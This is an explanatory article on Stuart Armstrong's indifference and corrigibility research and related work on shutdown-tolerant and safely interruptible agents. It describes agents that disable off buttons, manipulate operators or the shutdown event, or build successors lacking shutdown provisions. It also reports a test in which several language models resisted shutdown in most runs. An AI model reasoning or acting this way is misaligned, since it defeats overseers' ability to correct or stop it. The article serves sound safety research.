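# Stuart Armstrong on indifference, corrigibility and counterfactual oracles, 2015 to 2017

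## Why an agent may resist correction, and how indifference is meant to prevent it

In AI safety research, an agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. An agent is any program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. The shutdown problem is the narrower task of designing an agent that shuts down when told to and doesn't try to prevent or cause that order. Between 2015 and 2017, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a family of designs that aim to achieve this by adjusting the agent's rewards, without requiring anyone to fully understand its goals.

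Armstrong developed much of this work on the community blog LessWrong and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small research forum, and wrote up the more finished parts as workshop and conference papers. The root idea comes from Armstrong's five-page report *Utility indifference* (2010). In 2015, Armstrong published *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* and *Corrigibility*, the latter with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, with Laurent Orseau, followed in 2016, and work on question-answering systems and low-impact agents appeared in 2017. That December, Armstrong sorted the methods into one scheme in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*.

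### Goals and the incentive to stay on

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent tries to make the probability-weighted average of these numbers as high as possible. Designers of learning agents more often speak of reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and whose total it tries to raise. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. For a chess program, the utility of an outcome might be the number of games it wins in its lifetime, the reward might be one point per win, and the policy would be the rule that picks its moves.

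None of these definitions mentions survival, but a reason to survive tends to follow from them. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all goal-driven systems will protect their utility functions from modification and themselves from harm. Omohundro's blog post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) illustrates the argument with chess. A machine whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play while it is off, and a reason to resist being given a new goal, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off.

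Suppose that an agent gets a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it is shut down, that its operators will press the off button with probability one half, and that disabling the button reduces its utility by 1. The agent then has an incentive to disable the button, because its expected utility is 9 if it does and 5 if it leaves the button alone.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows formally that in small, fully observable environments, the best policy tends to avoid shutdown, because shutdown closes off every later option. The paper cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the result does not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a further argument is needed to show how avoiding shutdown would lead to the disempowerment of humanity.

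Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also finds a gap in the informal argument. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, so the fact that survival serves one of them does not settle what the agent will do on balance. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. With an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5, 2 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to comply.

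Thorstad disputes the claim that such resistance makes AI an existential risk, and the gap is a serious problem for that claim. It matters less for Armstrong's purpose, because a designer who cannot tell what an agent's goals are cannot assume they include respect for human wishes.

### Cake or Death

The same conflict arises when people want to change an agent's goals, or let it learn them. Designers who cannot write down the right values might have the agent ask for them, but then its current values influence whether it asks. Armstrong illustrates this with an example named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, which appears in his LessWrong post *Cake, or death!* and again in the 2015 paper. An agent gives even odds to two moral views, one that baking cakes is good and the other that causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first, and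 will then adopt whichever view they state.

If the agent does not ask, it causes three deaths, each of which it values at 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If it asks, half the time it hears "cake" and bakes one cake, which is worth 0.5 by its present mixed values. The other half of the time it hears "death" and causes three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, which is less than 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

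The mistake is that the agent scores its future actions by values it will no longer hold. If it instead scores them by the values it will hold after hearing the answer, asking is worth 1 if the answer is "cake" and 3 if it is "death". The average is 2, which beats the 1.5 from not asking. But the agent may still avoid asking if it can predict the answer. If it knows the programmers will reply "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. If cake had been easier to make than death, the agent would instead have schemed to get the question answered.

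Armstrong derives a condition that rules this out, called "conservation of expected ethics". No action may change, on average, the probability the agent gives to any set of values being correct. Similarly, a consistent reasoner cannot expect new evidence to push its beliefs in a known direction. The condition must also hold given any fact about the world. Suppose the agent does not yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to make, and expects to hear that the right value is the harder one. It still considers cake and death equally likely to be the right value, but hearing this would lower its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it has a reason not to listen.

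Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, so he turned to a cruder method that a designer could specify.

### The 2010 correction, step by step

An agent is indifferent to an event when it expects the same utility whether or not the event happens, so it gains nothing by changing the event's probability. In the 2010 report, the event is an explosion that would destroy an AI. Someone is ready to trigger it at the first hint of defection, but a capable AI would secure the detonator before defecting. One could remove that motive by making destruction worth exactly as much to the AI as successful defection. But this requires knowing how much the AI values defection, and anyone who knew that would make defection worthless instead.

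Armstrong made the correction depend on a random event. In his 2015 version, the off button sends a signal along a wire, and a random physical event X either lets the signal through (X = 1) or blocks it (X = 0).

1. Take all the possible worlds in which X takes place and group them by their history up to that moment. Worlds in the same group E are identical until X.
2. Split each group into E1, the worlds where the signal gets through, and E0, the worlds where it does not.
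3. Work out the average utility of each part, U(E1) and U(E0), weighting worlds by their probability.
4. Leave the utility function u as it was everywhere except in E1. There, replace it with

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

The two added terms are a compensatory reward, which cancels what the agent would gain or lose from the event. If shutdown is worth 0 and running on is worth 10, a shutdown world now scores 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. The expected value is then 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10, whatever the probability p that the signal gets through. An agent that would lose 1 unit of utility by disabling its button now gets 9 if it disables the button and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button alone.

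The correction does not flatten everything inside E1. Suppose shutdown worlds come in two equally likely kinds, worth 0 and 2. Their average is 1, so they score 9 and 11 after the correction: still 10 on average, and still in the old order. (The 2015 paper also gives a blunter version, which hands each shutdown world the utility of its twin in which X went the other way.)

Grouping by history preserves the agent's incentive to do good work. If one course of action leads to a future worth 20 when the agent keeps running, and another leads to a future worth 10, then shutdown counts as 20 after the first and 10 after the second, so the agent still prefers the first. Grouping also makes the indifference last, because anything the agent observes before X rules out either a whole group or none of it, which keeps the two averages equal.

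Armstrong gives two reasons for making X a physical random event, preferably a quantum measurement. First, the probability of such an event stays fixed, whereas a probability that only reflects ignorance changes as the agent learns. Second, U(E0) is an average over worlds in which the signal fails, so calculating it means dividing by the probability of failure. An agent that worked out in advance that failure was impossible would have to divide zero by zero. In practice, the chance of failure can be tiny, so that shutdown almost always works. The 2015 paper adds that a chance of exactly zero might interfere with the agent's reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

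The arithmetic above assumed that a world where someone presses the button and the signal fails is worth the same as a world where nobody presses it. Armstrong later conceded in a forum post, *All the indifference designs*, that the two can differ, because people who have tried and failed to shut a machine down may behave very differently from people who chose not to try. An agent that is indifferent to whether the signal gets through may therefore still care whether anyone presses the button. Suppose that after a failed press people reach for an axe, so that running on is worth only 4. Every press then counts as 4, leaving the button working is worth 7 on average, and the agent again does better by disabling it, which is worth 9.

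### Changing the goal instead of switching off

The 2015 paper extends the method from shutdown to a change of goals. In this part v stands for a new utility function that the operators want to install in place of u. A signal orders the change, and again a random event almost always lets it through (written u→v) but has a minute chance of blocking it for good (u→u). When the signal arrives, the agent's utility changes from u to

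v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u)

where E stands for the expected value, given the event named after the bar. The first term is the new goal. The second subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under that goal, which cancels any motive to bring the change about or to steer its operators towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. The third pays the agent what it would have expected to achieve had it kept the old goal, which cancels the motive to resist. If the old goal promised 10 and the new one promises 50, the agent expects 50 − 50 + 10 = 10 after the change. A new goal promising 1,000 would also leave it with 10.

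After the change, the two correction terms are fixed numbers, so the agent can pursue only v. Before the change, it can improve only the third term, so it pursues u as though it would go on doing so forever. Armstrong proves an odd consequence of this as a lemma. If offered a gain of 3 now or 5 later, the agent waits for the 5, even if it knows that its goal will have changed by then and that it will never collect. It will also sacrifice anything it may value in future for a small gain in present utility. Armstrong calls this a feature of the setup but allows that it may be undesirable.

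Readers of an earlier LessWrong version, *Proper value learning through indifference*, worried that such an agent would accept a new goal from a saboteur as readily as from its makers. The reply in the discussion was that the compensation applies only to changes made through the specified channel, and that the agent has its usual reasons to resist any other change. This leaves the problem of how to specify the channel, and it doesn't protect against a corrupt or mistaken person who has legitimate access to it.

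### Acting as if the event will not happen

If an agent's utility after shutdown is reset to equal its utility without shutdown, the agent plans as though the shutdown signal will always fail. Armstrong later called this effective disbelief, meaning that an agent's rewards, rather than a false belief, make it behave as if an event could never happen. The 2017 paper explains it with a coin. A person who expects to die if the coin lands heads, and who cares about nothing after death, would bet on tails at any odds, as if heads were impossible, because losses under heads do not count. Suppose a bet wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. Its expected value is normally −499.5. If every heads world scores a constant 0, the bet is worth 0.5, and the agent takes it even though it knows the coin is fair.

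The trick works only if the event is unriggable, meaning the agent cannot change its probability. If the agent could influence the coin and valued tails worlds more than the constant, it would try to prevent heads.

Armstrong objected to making the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button. He argued that "the button will never be pushed" is a complicated concept, hard to define in basic terms, and that feeding false beliefs to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. One commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that altering the agent's values instead was any better, because such an agent would draw the same implausible conclusions as one with the false belief, and the designer has to pick out the event in the agent's model of the world either way. The reply was that the agent with altered values "has no incorrect beliefs about the world" and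 merely gains nothing by using what it knows.

Until the event, the commenter seems to be right, and the 2017 paper proves much the same thing. Afterwards, an agent with the 2010 correction can differ from one that was certain the signal would fail. The agent that was certain has no consistent way to revise its beliefs when the signal arrives, while the corrected agent has had accurate beliefs all along and keeps its old ranking of whatever worlds remain.

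### The button as raw material

An indifferent agent has no reason to attack the button or to protect it. Armstrong says the agent may dismantle the button if it needs extra raw materials. In the running example, scrap worth 0.1 is enough, because dismantling the button then yields 10.1 instead of 10. Armstrong concluded that designers must combine indifference with more active measures, and the "Corrigibility" paper of the same year argues this more strongly.

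The problem is worse if the agent can rewrite itself. In the 2010 report, Armstrong expects a self-improving AI to carry the correction over into its new versions, but he grants that nothing guarantees it. The AI might, for instance, raise the value of defecting in worlds where the random event never happens. By 2017 he had described the extreme case for a change of goals, in which an exactly indifferent agent would be content to delete itself and hand control to a successor that pursues the old goal and has no provision for changing it.

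## What the 2015 "Corrigibility" paper found wrong with indifference, and the attempted repairs

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved theorems that formalized the worry that an indifferent agent would neglect its shutdown button. Armstrong's three co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. The four want an agent to tolerate correction, not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and stay correctable as it changes its own code or builds other systems.

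"Corrigibility" rejects two easy ways to make an agent accept correction. One is to penalise deception. An agent that expects its programmers to replace its goal still has a reason to mislead them, so a penalty would only lead it to look for ways of doing so that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. The other is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal and let it learn from people. Suppose the programmers define the goal as the inner satisfaction of all humans, and plan to correct the agent by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

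Thorstad is more hopeful about learning, because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end very badly, so an agent that cares about the outcome will often prefer to comply. That seems right for an agent whose idea of a bad outcome roughly matches ours. The drugging agent's idea is wrong, and it can't be corrected by any amount of evidence about satisfaction.

### Five requirements and a fixed reward

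The model has three steps. The agent takes an action, a1. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally it takes a second action, a2. The programmers have a utility function N for normal operation, which they don't fully trust, and a utility function S that rewards a safe shutdown. (Writing S is hard in itself, since an agent halfway through constructing a building can't simply let go of the controls.) They want to combine N and S into a single utility function that meets five requirements:

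1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues N.

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Theorems 1 and 2 show that the agent will give up utility to prevent a press if c is too low, and to cause one if c is too high. The earlier agent gets 10 for running on, expects a press with probability one half, and can disable the button at a loss of 1. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + c/2 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent disables it when c is below 8. If it can also guarantee a press, that is worth c, so it does this when c is above 10. Only values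 from 8 to 10 are safe, and the range shrinks as the loss from interfering gets smaller. If disabling the button loses the agent only 0.1, c must be at least 9.8.

Setting the shutdown reward too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low. An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button could do deliberate harm so that the programmers press it. No fixed reward stays right for long, either. An agent that wins a lottery expects more from continuing to run than it did before, so it now has a reason to avoid shutdown.

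### A reward that adjusts itself

Soares and colleagues therefore adapt Armstrong's compensatory reward. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is N. If somebody does, it is S + f(a1), where

f(a1) = E(N | no press, a1) − E(S | press, a1)

The first term makes up for what the agent loses and the second cancels what it would gain, as in Armstrong's formula for a change of goal. S cancels out on average, so the agent expects E(N | no press, a1) whether or not anyone presses the button.

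After a press, f(a1) is fixed, so the agent maximises S and shuts down (Theorem 3). Before a press, it picks the action with the highest E(N | no press, a1), and won't give up any N to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). It behaves exactly like an agent that pursues N and believes nobody will ever press the button (Theorem 5). This meets the first requirement and, on a suitable reading, the fifth.

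### Machines that ignore the button

Indifference fails the fourth requirement completely. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but the extra programming would lower N by 0.1. If it skips this work and someone presses the button, the machines keep going, an outcome worth −1,000 under S.

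With the extra work, N is worth 9.9 and a clean shutdown scores 0, so a press is worth 0 + 9.9 − 0 = 9.9. Without it, N is worth 10 and a press is worth −1,000 + 10 − (−1,000) = 10, so the agent skips the work. Theorem 6 proves in general that the agent takes the gain in N, however small, no matter how large the damage under S.

The balancing itself causes this, because the correction gives back whatever the agent loses under S. Soares and colleagues see a tension between requirements 4 and 5, since an agent that acts exactly like an N-maximiser before a press can't also give up any N to prepare for one. They don't know how much it should give up. Preparing "at all costs" would be a bad answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

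"Corrigibility" adds that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, though it still makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs. The first claim is hard to accept, because Armstrong's correction also subtracts the average value of the worlds where the shutdown signal gets through, so the damage done by a runaway machine again doesn't lower the agent's utility. Armstrong grants in a footnote that an indifferent agent might have no motive to preserve the mechanism for changing its values, or could build subagents that lack it, but he thought a small tweak might solve this.

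The page on utility indifference at Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, reports Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's argument that the 2010 design has the same flaw. The general lesson given there is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

### Managing the news

In the other failure, the agent manipulates the button. Suppose that N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E(N | no press) is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore expects 10 from building the arm and builds it, even though this doesn't make heads any more likely.

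By the same reasoning, the agent would dismantle an arm that pressed the button if the coin landed heads. A lottery with tiny odds could replace the coin, and researchers nicknamed such schemes "infinite improbability drives". An agent without access to its shutdown button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down in exactly those cases. If it realised that its programmers would shut it down after some piece of good news, it would have an incentive to change the programmers.

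Armstrong's random event stops the coin scheme from working. His correction compares a shutdown with the same history in which the signal fails to get through, rather than with worlds where nobody presses the button. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent gets 0, because that is what it would have had in the same tails world without the signal. Using the arm is then worth 5, no more than watching the coin.

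This works only if the agent can't influence the wire. If the agent could make the signal fail only on heads, every world with a failed signal would be a heads world, and the scheme could benefit the agent again.

An agent that can't reach the wire can still make bad bets. Suppose the signal fails once in a million presses. The agent offers someone a bet in which it hands over everything it owns if the signal gets through and collects ten times as much if the signal fails. Then it presses its own button. Its corrected utility depends only on what happens when the signal fails, so it values the bet as a certain win, and it almost certainly loses everything. It also breaks the third requirement, because it pressed the button to make the bet attractive.

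### Choosing a better event

Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, proposed basing the design on an event the agent can't influence, such as a chaotic physical process or the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process. This event replaces the random failure on the wire, and the agent again plans for the rare outcome in which a press has no effect.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised two problems in the comments. Reasoning from an extremely unlikely event can lead an agent to strange beliefs, because seeing such an event may make it doubt its whole picture of the world. The agent's behaviour also depends on how people react to a failed button press, a weakness Armstrong conceded in *All the indifference designs*. Christiano preferred to use events that are reasonably likely, but this is awkward for an off button, because the button would then be reasonably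 likely to fail in an emergency.

Another approach is to fix the probability of a press inside the agent's calculations, so that the agent sees no point in changing it. The Arbital page shows why this fails. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting Earth, and the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25 percent. If the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, it will act as if the asteroid had only a 25 percent chance of hitting.

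Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested that the assumed probability should at least match the true one, given the action the agent chooses. In the asteroid case there may be no such match. If the agent assumes a press is unlikely, it will tie the press to a hit, which makes a press 99 percent likely. If it assumes a press is very likely, it will tie the press to a miss, which makes a press 1 percent likely. Their actual proposal cuts the causal link between the button and whatever leads to a press, so that the agent gains nothing by tying the two together. The page's authors suspected that such an agent might misbehave in another way, by giving almost no probability to the world it is in.

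### Stratified indifference

In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) tried to make an agent indifferent between people choosing one goal and people choosing another, without relying on an odd world in which they try to change the goal and the signal fails.

In his example, people are equally likely to give an AI goal u or goal v. The AI has a lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning. If it wins, it can raise whichever goal people chose to a value of 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. Ordinary compensation would give the AI an incentive to arrange for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins. u would then be worth 1 whenever people chose it, and compensation would raise v to match, for an expected utility of 1.

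The stratified agent instead sorts worlds by the goal people would have chosen if it had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. It then scores each world by that goal, whatever people end up choosing. If the agent doesn't interfere, worlds where people would choose u are worth 0.1 on average and worlds where they would choose v are worth 0.55, which gives 0.325 overall. If it rigs the choice, the u worlds are still worth 0.1, but the v worlds are worth only 0.5 because the agent spends any winnings there on u. The overall value falls to 0.3, so the agent does better by not rigging the choice.

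A commenter found an arithmetic slip in the post, which gives v an initial value of 0.525 instead of 0.275. The slip doesn't affect the argument. The same commenter seems to have misread the post in thinking that Armstrong had the direction of the manipulation backwards. The commenter assumed that people would still choose freely if the ticket lost, but in Armstrong's scheme they choose u only if it wins.

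Taylor's objection was more serious. People would hardly ever shut down an AI that did nothing, so an agent guided by what they would have done in that case might ignore a real shutdown command. In her reading, the agent tries to find out whether its operators are patient, and shuts down only if they would have switched off an idle machine. Armstrong agreed. He also acknowledged that the agent has no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism by which people set its goal, so this repair does not solve the problem of the runaway machines.

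### The robot with the wristbands

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, which Armstrong later revised with Xavier O'Rourke, separates three goals. A designer may want the agent's reward to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event, want the agent to behave as if an event could never happen, or want it to switch rewards without preparing for the change.

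Their example is a robot at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to people old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for each drink it serves to someone without. Half the guests are adults, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. The robot can ask for identification, but it loses 1 point each time. A human checks one guest in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point from the robot.

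If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, it wrongly gives or refuses a wristband to a third of all guests, and the human catches one in a hundred of these mistakes. The fines average 1/300 per guest. Half the guests get a wristband, so the robot expects 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300 per guest. If it gives everyone a wristband, the human catches a minor once in 200 guests. The robot loses 1 in that case and earns 1 in all others, for an average of 99/100, so it gives everyone a wristband.

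The remedy is to make the bar reward depend on an unriggable event. The paper cites Fallenstein for the point that an agent will otherwise manipulate the events its reward depends on. One suitable event is "this guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification". This is true of adults and false of minors, whatever the robot does at the door. Extra wristbands then bring no extra reward, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

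This solution inherits Taylor's difficulty, because a hypothetical wristband, not the real one, controls the robot. The paper offers another construction for people who want to steer the agent with the actual event. The robot's bar reward counts only guests whom the human has checked at random, and is positive for adults and negative for minors. The robot can't affect who gets checked or how old they are, so it has no reason to hand out false wristbands. But once it is at the bar, it uses the wristband as evidence of which reward applies and serves accordingly.

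For a planned change of goal, Armstrong and O'Rourke return to compensation. When the robot moves to the bar, it loses the value it expects to earn there, so it gains nothing from giving out false wristbands beforehand. They note that an agent could delete this correction without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest letting it keep a fraction of the value it expects under the new goal, which would make the arrangement more stable. The fraction has to be very small, because with the paper's numbers, any share above 1/297 makes it worthwhile again to band everyone.

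### Later proposals

An unsigned commenter on the Arbital page objected to the whole approach, arguing that corrigibility ought to follow from something like intellectual humility and that indifference treats only the symptoms of its absence. Researchers doing later formal work have nonetheless kept looking for the right incentives.

*Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method closely related to Armstrong's. The method turns nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, using predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. According to the abstract, this does not reduce performance. The paper defines a corrigible goal as one that allows changes requested through designated channels, so designers still have to secure those channels.

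Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives up on making shutdown and survival exactly equal in value, since the slightest improvement to either would break the equality. A lack of preference can survive such improvements. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley wants agents to treat the length of their own operation this way. They should have preferences between possible lives of the same length, but choose at random between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are.

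In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose training this behaviour by reducing an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. Thornley reports that the method works well in simple agents.

The resulting agent acts roughly as if nothing it did could change its chance of shutdown, whereas Armstrong's agent acts as if shutdown will never come. This removes the motive to sacrifice anything to lengthen or shorten its life. It may not remove the incentive to manage the news, since the agent in the asteroid example also treated the chance of a button press as fixed. Thornley sets aside whether the agent repairs safety measures or builds obedient successors, so the runaway machines remain a problem.

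Thorstad objects to how much reward Thornley's kind of agent may give up. In one small game, play lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both available coins. Thornley's agent presses it only some of the time, and would do the same however much the longer game offered, so there is no limit to what it might lose. Some of that loss is intended, because Thornley wants to avoid agents that always postpone shutdown when doing so earns them more. But the agent will be just as unreliable about staying on when its users need it to.

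*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines such incomplete preferences with utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) centers on a strict ranking of this sort. Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment where an agent can switch itself off, tamper with its reward, or earn reward from outcomes that people consider catastrophic. He instead gives the agent five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing its task. The goals' weights are so far apart that success at the task can never make up for failure at a higher-priority goal.

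Nayebi's proposal addresses both failures. The agent will give up any amount of task reward to preserve its off switch, and Nayebi extends this guarantee to agents that create other agents, with a bound on the probability of a violation if the agent learns its goals imperfectly. One of Nayebi's suggested measures of side effects penalises any change the agent makes to the chance that someone switches it off, so the arm that presses the button on tails would count as a side effect.

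The burden falls largely on the overseers. The agent earns its highest-priority reward by proposing an action and waiting for permission, so it waits whenever it can. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on average also assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they expect its proposed action to be worse for them than shutting it down.

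## Safely interruptible agents

Soares and colleagues' agent is given its utility function in advance and calculates what to do. Many practical agents instead learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and an operator may have to interrupt one many times while it is still learning. In 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* how to keep such an agent from learning to avoid or seek these interruptions.

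"Safely Interruptible Agents" uses the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. These interruptions lower the average reward for the outside job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers chose the right rewards, but the robot treats the interruptions as part of its task.

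The LessWrong post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows that deleting the interrupted episodes from the robot's experience can introduce a new bias. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives a reward of 1 a third of the time and otherwise leads to a place where an operator always interrupts the robot. After the interrupted episodes are deleted, the second action seems to give a reward of 1 every time, although its expected reward is only 1/3.

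### Replacing the policy

Orseau and Armstrong leave the agent's observations alone and temporarily replace its policy. When an operator interrupts the robot, it follows a fixed interruption policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. In its own records, it looks as though the robot chose to do this. If h is the history so far and a is an action, the agent acts according to

P(a | h) = θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

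Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the interruption policy, and I(h) is 1 when someone calls for an interruption and 0 when nobody does (values in between are allowed). The number θ is the probability that the agent obeys the call. It is part of the agent's program and does not depend on how often people press the button.

If θ were 1 from the start, an agent that people always interrupted in a certain state would never try other actions there, and couldn't learn which works best. So θ has to start lower and rise towards 1 slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. In one suitable schedule, on the nth visit to a state, the agent ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n and tries a random action with probability 1/√n, so it does both with probability 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, which guarantees that the agent keeps trying every action. If the first two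 probabilities fell as 1/n instead, the sum for doing both would be finite and exploration could stop.

Under this schedule, the agent ignores one interruption in ten on its hundredth visit to a state and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. Another schedule depends only on the total number of steps, t, and sets θ to 1 − 1/log t. After a million steps, the agent still ignores about 7 percent of interruptions, and it would need about 10^43 steps to get down to 1 percent. Multiplying the chance of disobeying by a small constant makes the agent ignore fewer interruptions but slows exploration.

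### What counts as safe

A learning agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. To state this formally, let V(π, h) be the total reward that policy π can expect after history h, with later rewards discounted, and let π* be the best policy in a world without interruptions. The agent's policy π is safely interruptible if, for every rule for calling interruptions and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which

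V(π*, h) − V(π, h) → 0

with probability 1, where h is the history that the interrupted agent actually produces. Both values assume that interruptions stop from then on, so rewards lost to earlier interruptions don't count against the agent. There is also a weak version, which only requires the average of this gap over time to go to zero.

An agent that maximizes its reward given the interruptions fails even the weak version. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a world of two states and a discount of 0.5, so that a reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. In the first state, the agent can take action b, which gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it there, or action a, which gives a reward of 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, the agent earns 1 for a and 0 for b, and an interruption forces it to take b.

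Without interruptions, the agent should always choose a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving to the second state is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, even if the agent receives every reward from the third step on in full. Staying in the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent therefore stays there forever, nobody interrupts it, and its value remains 0.2 below that of the best policy.

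### Why the learning rule matters

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards the reward just received, r, plus the discounted value of what comes next. In Q-learning, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

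and in Sarsa it is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount and s′ is the new state. Q-learning uses the highest-valued action available in s′, whatever the agent does next. This makes it an off-policy method, one that can learn the value of the best policy while following another. Sarsa uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, so it is on-policy: it learns the value of the policy it is following, interruptions included.

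In the two-state world, suppose the table already has the correct values for the second state without interruptions, 2 for a and 1 for b. The agent moves there from the first state, earns 1, and is then forced to take b. Q-learning values the move at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa values it at 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the agent is interrupted on half of all visits, Sarsa's estimate drifts towards 1.75, and the agent learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

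Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to draw a′ from its own policy after an interruption instead of using the action it was forced to take. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and this "Safe Sarsa" are safely interruptible in the strong sense, and that ordinary Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense. The positive results assume a finite world in which every state can be reached from every other, along with bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and endless exploration. The agents end up with the same effective disbelief as Armstrong's earlier designs, but nobody has to calculate a compensatory reward.

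### An idealised agent

Few real environments are small enough for a table, and some mistakes can't be undone, so Orseau and Armstrong also adapted an idealised agent by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. It goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random. At the original exploration rate, θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would still ignore 38 percent of interruptions after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often, which cut the figure to 7 percent.

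Orseau and Armstrong prove that the modified agent is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment, but only in the weak sense, which allows it to keep making bad choices forever as long as they become rare enough. The theorem doesn't cover environments that involve chance. Its standard is an optimal agent placed in the same situation, so an agent that has ruined its own prospects can still meet it.

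### The button in practice

Newspapers described the result as "Google's big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues called this misleading. They point out that installing a kill switch is easy and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

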